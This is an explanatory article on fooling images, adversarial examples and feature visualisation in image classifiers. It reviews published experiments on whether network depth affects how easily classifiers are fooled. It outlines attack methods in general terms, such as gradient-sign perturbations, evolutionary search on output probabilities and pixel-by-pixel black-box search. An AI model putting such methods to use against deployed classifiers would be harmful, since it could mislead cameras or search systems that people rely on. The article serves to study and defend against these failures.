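# Are deeper neural networks easier to fool, and what does feature visualisation show about it?

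## What are fooling images, adversarial examples and feature visualisations?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a probability. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers also pick an output and compute a picture that produces it, to find out what a network has learned or how it fails.

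An adversarial example is a natural input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. A fooling image is one that people judge to belong to no class but a model classifies with high confidence. A feature visualisation is an input made to strongly activate a chosen part of a network, so that people can see what that part responds to. Their purposes differ, but all three are computed in nearly the same way, which is why people so readily draw conclusions about one from another.

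### From pixels to probabilities

A neural network that classifies images receives each image as a list of numbers. A greyscale handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard practice dataset, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it becomes 784 numbers. These pass through a sequence of layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each sum is called a unit. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a channel is the set of units that apply the same small filter at different places in the image. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels.

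Depth is the number of layers that a network applies in sequence, and width is the number of units or channels in a layer. For example, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a digit classifier with two layers of 100 units followed by ten outputs, one for each digit. They trained another with two layers of 200 units followed by the same ten outputs, which is wider but equally deep. They also trained classifiers with a depth of one, which go straight from the pixels to the ten outputs.

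Layer position is where a layer sits inside one network, which is different from how many layers the network has. Researchers often call the late layers "deep", so the two are easy to confuse. A picture of what a late unit responds to may well look stranger than a picture for an early unit, but both come from the same network, so comparing them doesn't show how that network differs from a shallower one.

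The last layer gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If S_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Confidence, as the word is used throughout, is the probability of the top class.

### How confidence can rise without more evidence

A classifier with three classes, lion, library and motorcycle, might produce logits of 2, 1 and 0 for an image. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the classifier gives "lion" a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. The table below compares three ways of changing this image.

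| Change to the logits | Lion | Library | Motorcycle | Confidence in "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Raise lion by 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Lower the other two by 4 | 2 | −3 | −4 | 99.1% |
| Lower lion by 3 and the others by 7 | −1 | −6 | −7 | 99.1% |

All three changes produce the same confidence because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the last row, the classifier is still 99.1% confident even though the score for "lion" has gone down. The classifier also can't answer "none of these" unless someone adds a class for it, because the probabilities must sum to one over lions, libraries and motorcycles, whatever the picture shows. Confidence therefore measures how strongly the classifier favours one class over the others, not how familiar the image is.

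The same point holds for small steps. The derivative of P_c with respect to its own logit is P_c(1 − P_c), and with respect to the logit of a rival class k it is −P_c P_k. At the starting logits, these are 0.223 for lion, −0.163 for library and −0.060 for motorcycle. The two negative derivatives add up to −0.223, so lowering both rival logits by a small amount raises the probability of lion exactly as much as raising the lion logit by that amount. A classifier with a thousand classes has 999 rival logits that can be lowered.

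For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made pictures of a class by maximising its logit rather than its probability. When they tried the probability, the results were "not visually prominent". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from logits but were less sure why. Maximising the probability may work less well because the search pushes down the evidence for other classes, or simply because softmax is hard to optimise through. The derivative of the probability with respect to the class's logit, P_c(1 − P_c), gives the second explanation some support. It is close to zero when the probability is near zero or one, so a search that starts where the class is very unlikely gets only a faint signal.

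### One procedure, three problems

For any output of a network, one can compute how fast that output rises as each pixel's value rises. The list of these rates, one per pixel, is the gradient of the output with respect to the image. Call the chosen output g and the image x. A small step along the gradient,

x ← x + α ∇g(x),

with α a small step size, raises g, and many such steps can raise it a great deal. Training relies on the same calculus, known as backpropagation, but there the images stay fixed and the weights move. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves.

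Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of a class score to highlight the part of a photograph that mattered for that class. Near any given image, the score behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient supplies its weights. The largest entries therefore mark the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most. An attacker could use the same information to choose which pixels to change.

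**The adversarial example.** Start from a natural image x that the network classifies correctly, and choose a wrong class t. Then

maximise P_t(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value; the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) instead minimises the training loss for the label t within the budget, which is the same problem when the loss is the usual −log P_t. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can drop t and lower the probability of the correct class.

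Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change to the image that produces it, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step that moves every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to make Google's large image classifier GoogLeNet label a panda a "gibbon".

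**The fooling image.** Choose a class c, start anywhere, and

maximise P_c(x).

This problem does not involve a natural image, so it has no budget for changes to one. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average image of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, and added a little noise. They then followed the gradient until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. They also used evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. The formula does not require the result to be unrecognisable, so a person has to judge that it doesn't show an object of the chosen class. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues use an older name, rubbish-class examples, for unrecognisable inputs that the network classifies confidently.

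**The feature visualisation.** Choose a unit, a channel or a class, write a(x) for its activation, and

maximise a(x) − λR(x).

R is a regulariser, a penalty or constraint that keeps the image closer to natural ones, and λ sets its weight. Simonyan and colleagues used the class logit for a and the squared L2 norm of the image for R. Olah and colleagues list a single neuron, a whole channel, a whole layer, a class logit and a class probability as choices for a, each of which shows something different about the network.

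| | Adversarial example | Fooling image | Feature visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to maximise | P_t(x′), for a wrong class t | P_c(x), for any class c | a(x) − λR(x) |
| Starting point | A natural image | Anything | Usually noise or a blank image |
| Restraint on the image | The budget ε around the start | None beyond legal pixel values | The regulariser |
| Test of success | The model's answer is wrong | Confidence is high and people see no such object | People learn what the unit responds to |

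Small changes turn the problem in one column into the problem in another. The visualisation problem becomes the fooling problem if λ is zero and a is a class probability. It becomes an attack if the search starts from a photograph and a hard limit on the change replaces the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues built their gradient method by following Simonyan's, but aimed for a confident classification instead of a recognisable picture. François Fleuret's deep learning course also covers visualisations and adversarial examples in one lecture, *Optimizing inputs*.

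Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Olah and colleagues write that optimisation without any constraint on the image ends in "adversarial examples". Under the definitions used here, the result is a fooling image if the target is a class and the confidence is high. It is not an adversarial example, because no natural image lies within a small perturbation budget of it. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, treat confidently classified nonsense as a related but separate type of image, and remark that researchers often produce it for visualisation rather than attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' picture, an adversarial example lies very close to a photograph, just across the boundary between two classes, while a fooling image lies deep inside one class's region and far from every photograph.

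### Where the methods came from

Feature visualisation came before the other two, in June 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They started with an image of random pixels and repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient that increased one hidden unit's activation, rescaling the image after each step to the average norm of the training examples. Their networks were small by later standards, with three layers trained on digits or on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, but this was no longer true for networks trained on 20 × 20 patches.

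Two 2013 papers applied the idea to large classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples", and the first half of their paper examines the real images that most strongly activate particular units. Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and were, to their knowledge, the first to do so for an ImageNet classifier. Nguyen and colleagues presented the fooling images in December 2014.

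### The inference from strange pictures to weak networks

In its strongest form, the argument connecting these results is that deeper networks should be easier to fool. Feature visualisation looks for what a network has learned about lions by finding the input that it scores highest as a lion. If the search is unconstrained, a deep image classifier can score static or an unrecognisable pattern as a lion with near-total confidence. So what the network has learned matches lions only on ordinary photographs. An attacker needs such a gap, and can find it with the same gradient that visualisation uses. More depth should make this worse because each layer is another non-linear step that can magnify the previous layer's output. A longer chain of layers leaves more room for an odd pattern to drive a logit to an extreme, and for a tiny change in the pixels to grow into a large change in the answer.

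Nguyen and colleagues warn that fooling images could lead to "costly exploits", such as white noise that passes for a face at a security camera, or a background pattern that misleads an image search engine about the subject of a web page. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks learn "fairly discontinuous" mappings from input to output. Goodfellow and colleagues, however, call it a misconception that rubbish-class errors are mainly a problem of deep networks, and they say much the same of adversarial examples, because shallow linear classifiers have both faults.

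The trouble with the argument is that it answers three questions with one piece of evidence.

- Is a network confident far from its data? Fooling images bear directly on this, and so do visualisations whose target is a class probability.
- Do small changes to natural inputs mislead it? Only a test that starts from natural inputs and respects a budget can settle this.
- Does either of these depend on depth?

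Resistance to fooling images does not imply resistance to adversarial examples, or vice versa. A classifier with an additional "none of these" output could correctly reject static and every other kind of nonsense, yet still call a panda a gibbon after a change too small to see. Another classifier could give a constant answer within a distance ε of every photograph, yet still label television static a motorcycle with 99% confidence, because the static is farther than ε from any photograph. Which failure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can hold any picture up to a camera does not need to stay near a natural image, but someone who must get an altered photograph past a human reviewer does.

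Finding out whether deeper networks are easier to fool requires giving at least two networks of different depth the same test, because a picture from a single network cannot show the effect of depth. It is best if the networks are similar in width, training and accuracy, but this is hard to arrange because adding layers tends to change the number of weights and the accuracy as well.

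## How were deep networks fooled with unrecognisable images?

Nguyen and colleagues tested two pre-trained classifiers supplied with Caffe, a free software package. AlexNet sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs, and its top prediction is wrong for 42.6% of test images, a respectable error rate at the time. LeNet classifies MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.94%. Most of the fooling images came from evolutionary search, which improves a population of images through random change and selection.

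### Breeding an image

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, works on all the classes at once. It keeps an archive with one place for each class, and each place holds the image that has scored highest for that class so far. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Make a copy and change it at random.
3. Run the network on the copy and read off the probability of every class.
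4. Wherever the copy beats the image that holds a class's place, put the copy there instead.

One copy can replace the images for several classes at once, so related classes often end up with similar images. The search uses only the network's output probabilities, so someone could run it without knowing the weights.

The effect of a random change depends on how the algorithm stores an image. With direct encoding, it stores the pixel values, 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels. The values start as random noise. Each initially has a 10% chance of changing at every step, and this chance halves every thousand generations. The resulting images look like television static.

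With pattern encoding, the algorithm stores a small function, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The CPPN combines simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and a sine wave applied to the vertical position makes it repeat from top to bottom. Because a mutation changes the function, it can alter the whole picture.

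Pattern encoding can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder, who choose which images will breed, had used it to make pictures that they named after familiar objects, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name its breeder gave it. So the encoding does not explain why other images made with it were unrecognisable.

### What the searches found

With either encoding, LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% within just 200 generations, though none of the images looked like handwritten digits. The pattern images did share some features with the digits, however. Those labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

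Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so they moved on to AlexNet. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, AlexNet's median confidence across the thousand classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. With pattern encoding, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real photographs was 60.3% overall, 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. AlexNet was therefore about as confident in a typical pattern image as in a typical photograph that it classified correctly. A confidence threshold that rejected half of the pattern images would also reject about half of the photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

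The figure for direct encoding was low because the search was short. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both searches on AlexNet and got similar medians, 25.89% with direct encoding and 90.81% with pattern encoding. When they increased the trials per class for direct encoding from 8,000 to 50,000, its median rose to 99.91%.

Nguyen and colleagues' third method was gradient ascent, which they also tried with regularisers. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at each step made parts of the objects easier to recognise and lowered the network's average confidence from 99.99% to 98.6%. With heavier blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence, though some images became clearer.

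The pattern images often contain features of the class that AlexNet assigns to them. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not the rest of the object. Many of the images repeat one element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. They inferred that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects, since a real scene rarely contains dozens of fox ears.

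The pattern search had the most trouble finding images that AlexNet would confidently label as dogs or cats. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on ImageNet having far more classes for dogs and cats than for, say, cars. One is that AlexNet was trained on more images of dogs and cats, so it may have overfitted them less. Another possible explanation is that an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel also scores high for other spaniels, so softmax splits the probability between them. If the second explanation is right, the lower confidence doesn't mean that AlexNet is better at distinguishing dogs from patterns.

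### Do the images fool other networks?

Some images made to fool one network also fooled others, which suggests that the search did not only exploit accidents of one network's training. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the pattern images made for one copy got the same top label from the other, but only 6.1% got that label from both with at least 99% confidence. The overlap was smaller between networks of different design. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images made for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those made for AlexNet. Both rates are far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes.

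The search also found images that fooled several networks averaged together. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images using the mean output of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 90% confidence, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

### Training a network to reject fooling images

An obvious remedy is to add a class for fooling images and train the network to use it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with pattern images on both datasets.

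On MNIST, the researchers added 6,000 fooling images to the training set as an eleventh class and retrained LeNet. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added some of those to the training set, and repeated the process. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, yet newly evolved images still received a median confidence of 99.15%. The median fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it recovered each time.

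On ImageNet, one round of training with fooling images made the network much harder to fool. The researchers added 9,000 of these images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and trained a new network. The median confidence for images from the pattern search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect that pattern images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are themselves simple strokes.

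The retrained network had probably learned to spot a style of image. When Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. Images made by another method might therefore fool it.

Gupta and colleagues found much weaker protection when they retrained three ImageNet networks with an extra class. The median for pattern images fell only from 90.81% to 83.97% on AlexNet, and it rose from 51.62% to 60.05% on ResNet-50, a later convolutional network. Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50 against direct encoding, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. But they retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a network on the enlarged dataset for ten days. The newer result therefore shows that retraining the last layer is not enough, but it doesn't overturn the older result.

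### Why would a classifier be confident about nonsense?

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is based on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, y), which can also be used to compute p(x), the probability of the image itself.

The two are related by

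p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x),

and the division removes any information about how unusual the image is. Suppose there are only two equally common classes, and that a patch of static has a probability of 10⁻¹² among lion pictures and 10⁻¹⁵ among library pictures. It is absurdly unlikely to be either. Yet it is a thousand times likelier as a lion, so p(lion | x) is 1000/1001, or 99.9%. A generative model could report that p(x) is tiny and discount the answer, but a discriminative model has no such quantity to report.

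A discriminative model is also easy to fool because it divides the whole space of possible images among its classes. The training photographs fill only a small part of each class's region, so a search has plenty of room to find images unlike them. Nguyen and colleagues support this by citing Goodfellow and colleagues, who attribute large regions of high confidence to the nearly linear behaviour of classifiers.

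The argument is plausible, but the study did not test it, because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's. The argument also does not rely on depth, since a discriminative classifier with a single layer divides up the space of images too.

### Unrecognisable to whom?

Nguyen and colleagues called the images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but reported no experiment with human viewers. Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran several such experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, each with about 200 people online. They told most participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels.

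In their first experiment, each participant saw 48 pattern images and, for each one, chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and 98% of them did better than chance. When the alternative was AlexNet's own second choice, such as "pretzel" against "bagel", 91% of participants still beat chance. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% did, and 90% did when the question was "What is this?" Even with eight images of static, made by direct encoding, 81% of participants beat chance.

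Zhou and Firestone don't claim that people would recognise these pictures without a list of labels. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* it. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier with a fixed set of labels can't express this difference, and the participants in these experiments couldn't either.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, first objected to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match AlexNet once on average, so two matches were enough to put a participant above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By that rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with AlexNet, because 26.4% would get two or more matches and another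 37.2% would get exactly one. The average participant matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people who saw all 48 labels matched it on even half of the images.

A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, so it hardly counts as a fooling image. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

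Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, participants saw ten of the pattern images with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%. For example, a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled a volcano came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The researchers picked these alternatives by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% isn't a neutral estimate of what people can see. But AlexNet's possible outputs included the same alternatives and hundreds of other labels, and it still gave its label more than 99% confidence.

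Agreement also depended on how the image was made. It was at chance for directly encoded MNIST images and for static that the researchers made by following the gradient of AlexNet or ResNet-18. None of the individual static images produced agreement significantly above chance. Zhou and Firestone had noticed that the static in their own experiment often contained a small object near the centre, which may explain why their participants did better.

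People can partly recognise what many of the pattern images show, but can recognise nothing in the static produced by following a gradient. AlexNet classifies both kinds of image with high confidence, so how strange a fooling image looks depends heavily on the search method that produced it.

### Did the deeper network do worse?

Nguyen and colleagues did not set out to study depth, and their two networks differ in almost everything.

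| | LeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with learned weights | 4 | 8 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.3 million |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Values to set in direct encoding | 784 | 196,608 |
| Median confidence, direct encoding | 99.99% after 200 generations | 21.59% after 20,000 |
| Median confidence, pattern encoding | 99.99% after 200 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 |

The deeper network was harder to fool in these figures, but they don't show that depth was the reason. The AlexNet search had 250 times as many values to set and a hundred times as many classes to fill, and a longer search closed the gap. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers and would have made a better comparison with AlexNet. But they reported only how well those images transferred, not how confident GoogLeNet was in them.

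Gupta and colleagues come closer to a comparison, because they ran the same searches on three networks trained on the same thousand classes. The networks were AlexNet, which has 8 layers; ResNet-50, which has 50; and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another in 12 successive blocks of several layers each. Besides the two older searches, the researchers used a simpler one of their own, called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the probability of the target class. The final image is still nearly black, with fewer than 4% of its pixels changed. The table gives the median confidence for each search.

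| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern encoding, original length | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Pattern encoding, extended | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, original length | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, extended | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool in three of the five searches, and AlexNet, which has the fewest layers, was the hardest in the other two. These results don't support the idea that depth makes networks easier to fool in this way, since we would then expect ResNet-50 to do consistently worse than AlexNet. However, the table can't isolate the effect of depth, because the networks also differ in design, accuracy and training.

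### Tests on newer vision models

ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, and no one seems to have published the same test of softmax confidence on unrecognisable images for a classifier released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest experiments use models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for images with similar content. Software can then label or retrieve an image by comparing embeddings. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger (2023) attacked CLIP, which produces embeddings for both images and captions. A single image, unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions, could score high for many captions at once.

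In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3, an image model from 2025. They represented each ImageNet class by the average embedding of 50 photographs. Starting from a white image, they made random changes to single colour values and kept those that moved the image's embedding closer to the chosen class. After 50,000 attempts, they had changed about 0.6% of the values, and the image looked like a blank sheet with coloured dots. For 85.8% of the classes, the image's embedding was closer to the intended class than to any of the other 999. The same number of dots placed at random did no better than chance.

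This result extends the older ones to similarity scores, which, unlike softmax probabilities, don't have to add up to one. With these scores, an image can be unlike every class, as the blank white image was. Yet the dotted images had a median similarity of 0.64 to their target class, slightly above the 0.61 of real photographs of that class. The forced choice in softmax therefore can't be the only reason models mistake nonsense images for familiar things.

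However, the dotted images usually stop fooling the model after mild compression or cropping. Fewer than 1% of the images made for either DINOv3 or OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) also fooled the other model. An attacker would need access to the model's scores and a way to deliver the exact file.

The study also ran the search on three sizes of DINOv3. It succeeded for 96.5% of the classes on the small model, 85.8% on the base model and 72.5% on the large one. The small and base models both have 12 blocks and differ in width, so depth can't explain the first drop. The large model, which the search fooled least often, has 24 blocks and is also wider.

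## Why are networks confident far from their training data, and does it take depth?

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that classifiers fail on strange inputs because their calculations are too close to linear. They first proposed this to explain adversarial examples, then extended it to fooling images. The argument applies even to a one-layer classifier, so if it is right, neither adversarial examples nor fooling images require depth.

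### How small changes add up

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise a logit as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight, so that all the changes push the logit in the same direction. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, ignoring signs, the logit rises by

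ε × m × n.

The perturbation budget limits the change to each input, but not the number of inputs. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the size of the image makes a large difference:

| Image | Inputs (n) | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale digit, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 0.05 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 10.5 |

If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 0.05 in a class's logit multiplies the odds of that class by about 1.06, while a rise of 10.5 multiplies them by nearly 38,000. Random changes of the same size to the inputs have almost no effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01, randomly adding or subtracting 0.007 at each of the 150,528 inputs would typically move the logit by only about 0.03.

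The table assumes the average weight is the same for both images. If training on larger images produced proportionally smaller weights, m × n would stay constant and the extra pixels would not help the attacker.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers often choose nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, in many of their experiments. When they moved an image of a handwritten digit along the direction of their one-step attack, a maxout network's logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends and became more extreme the farther the image moved.

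### Confidence in random noise

A linear classifier can be confident far from its training data because its scores never level off. Moving an input in a direction that favours one class keeps widening that class's lead, even after the input no longer resembles anything in the training data. If networks behave this way, an input far from the data should often get a confident label, even if no one searched for an input that would.

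Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers trained on MNIST with 10,000 random inputs, drawing each of the 784 pixel values from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
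| Maxout network, separate output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis network | 0% | – |

Softmax regression has only one layer but still made errors on most of the noise, so this failure doesn't require depth.

The maxout network did worse, but depth may not be the reason, since the two classifiers also differ in their units, number of weights and accuracy. Changing the maxout network's output (second row of the table) lowered its error rate by 30 percentage points, most of the 39-point gap between the original network and softmax regression. The changed network gave each digit its own probability between 0 and 1, and the ten probabilities did not have to sum to one, so it could reject every digit.

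The noise was also unlike any real image file. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, but about two-thirds of the values in this noise would be negative or greater than 1. The test therefore shows how a classifier behaves far from its training data, but not how often camera static would fool it.

In a similar test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network made errors on 93.4% of the noise. It labelled about half of it "frog" and none of it "airplane". Getting a particular label was slightly harder. Adding a single step along the gradient of the chosen class's probability to the noise produced that label 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the thousands of generations of evolution used to make the earlier fooling images were unnecessary, at least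 for small datasets.

### Why radial-basis networks behave differently

A radial-basis network measures how close an input is to a set of stored points, called centres. Its score for a class can be written as

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where x_l is a centre, α_kl is the weight that connects it to class k, and γ controls how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from every centre, all the exponentials are close to zero, so all the logits are too. Softmax then gives every class about the same probability.

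*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a distance from the centres beyond which every class is guaranteed nearly the same probability. For example, if there are ten classes, γ = 1, and the absolute differences between any two classes' weights add up to at most 100, then each class has a probability between 9% and 11% once an input is at least 2.64 units from every centre.

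However, radial-basis units also respond weakly to ordinary variations of familiar things. The shallow network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested had a mean confidence of only 60.6% on normal MNIST digits. They also tried deeper networks with radial-basis and other quadratic units, but those that resisted adversarial changes had high error rates even on their training data. The 0% error rate on noise shows that a classifier can avoid this overconfidence, but not that one as accurate as a modern network can do so in the same way.

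### Fooling a one-layer ImageNet classifier

In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Andrej Karpathy tested whether shallow classifiers have the same problem with photographs, which are more complex than MNIST digits. He trained linear classifiers on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Each classifier had 12.3 million weights but only one layer.

Linear classifiers were easy to fool because the gradient of a logit with respect to the image is just the list of its weights. Karpathy could get any image classified as a "goldfish" by adding a small multiple of the goldfish weights to it. This worked on photographs and on random noise.

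The classifiers differed in their weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. One with strong weight decay had an accuracy of 1.6%, and the images that fooled it looked noticeably different from the originals. Another with very little weight decay had an accuracy of 2.8% and gave 100% confidence to the wrong class for images that looked almost unchanged. When the weights are smaller, fooling the classifier takes larger changes to the image, as the formula ε × m × n predicts. All these classifiers had a depth of one, so networks can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled for reasons unrelated to depth.

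The best of the classifiers was right only 3% of the time, so fooling one is less impressive than fooling a good classifier. Karpathy also cautioned that the effect of weight decay might not carry over to deeper models.

### Why scaling up an image makes a ReLU network confident

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the origin in almost any direction. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected layers, convolutional layers and residual layers, which add a layer's input back to its output.

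The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. For every input in a region, the same units output zero and the others pass their values on, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor s. The scaled images lie along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line that leaves it cannot come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

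f_k(sx) = s(v_k · x) + a_k,

where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to s. The constants matter less and less, and softmax pushes the probability of the leading class towards 1.

For example, suppose there are two classes, the constants are zero, and the gap between the logits grows by 0.5 for each unit of scale. The last column shows the effect of halving all the logits in an attempt to make the network less confident.

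| Scale s | Gap between the logits | Confidence | Confidence with the logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Dividing the logits by a fixed number, such as two, only delays the rise in confidence, so it cannot solve the problem.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The theorem also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest score.

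The number of layers does not appear in the theorem. A linear classifier is the simplest case, with a single region covering the whole space. Depth affects the regions and their weights, so it could change how much scaling it takes to reach a given confidence, but the theorem does not predict whether a deeper network would need more or less.

### What happens when pixels have a maximum value?

The theorem doesn't directly apply to image files because pixel values are bounded. If they must lie between 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.5 can only double before it reaches the limit. Scaling up an image as the proof requires may therefore push its pixels out of range long before confidence gets close to 100%.

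The limit on pixel values removes the mathematical guarantee, but Hein and colleagues found that networks were overconfident anyway. They multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that made a network 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1, which pushes about 88% of the values above the maximum of 1. They then replaced every value above 1 with 1, which leaves a mostly white image with scattered specks. The CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident in 99.9% of these images. On the other three datasets, the share was between 98.7% and 99.9%.

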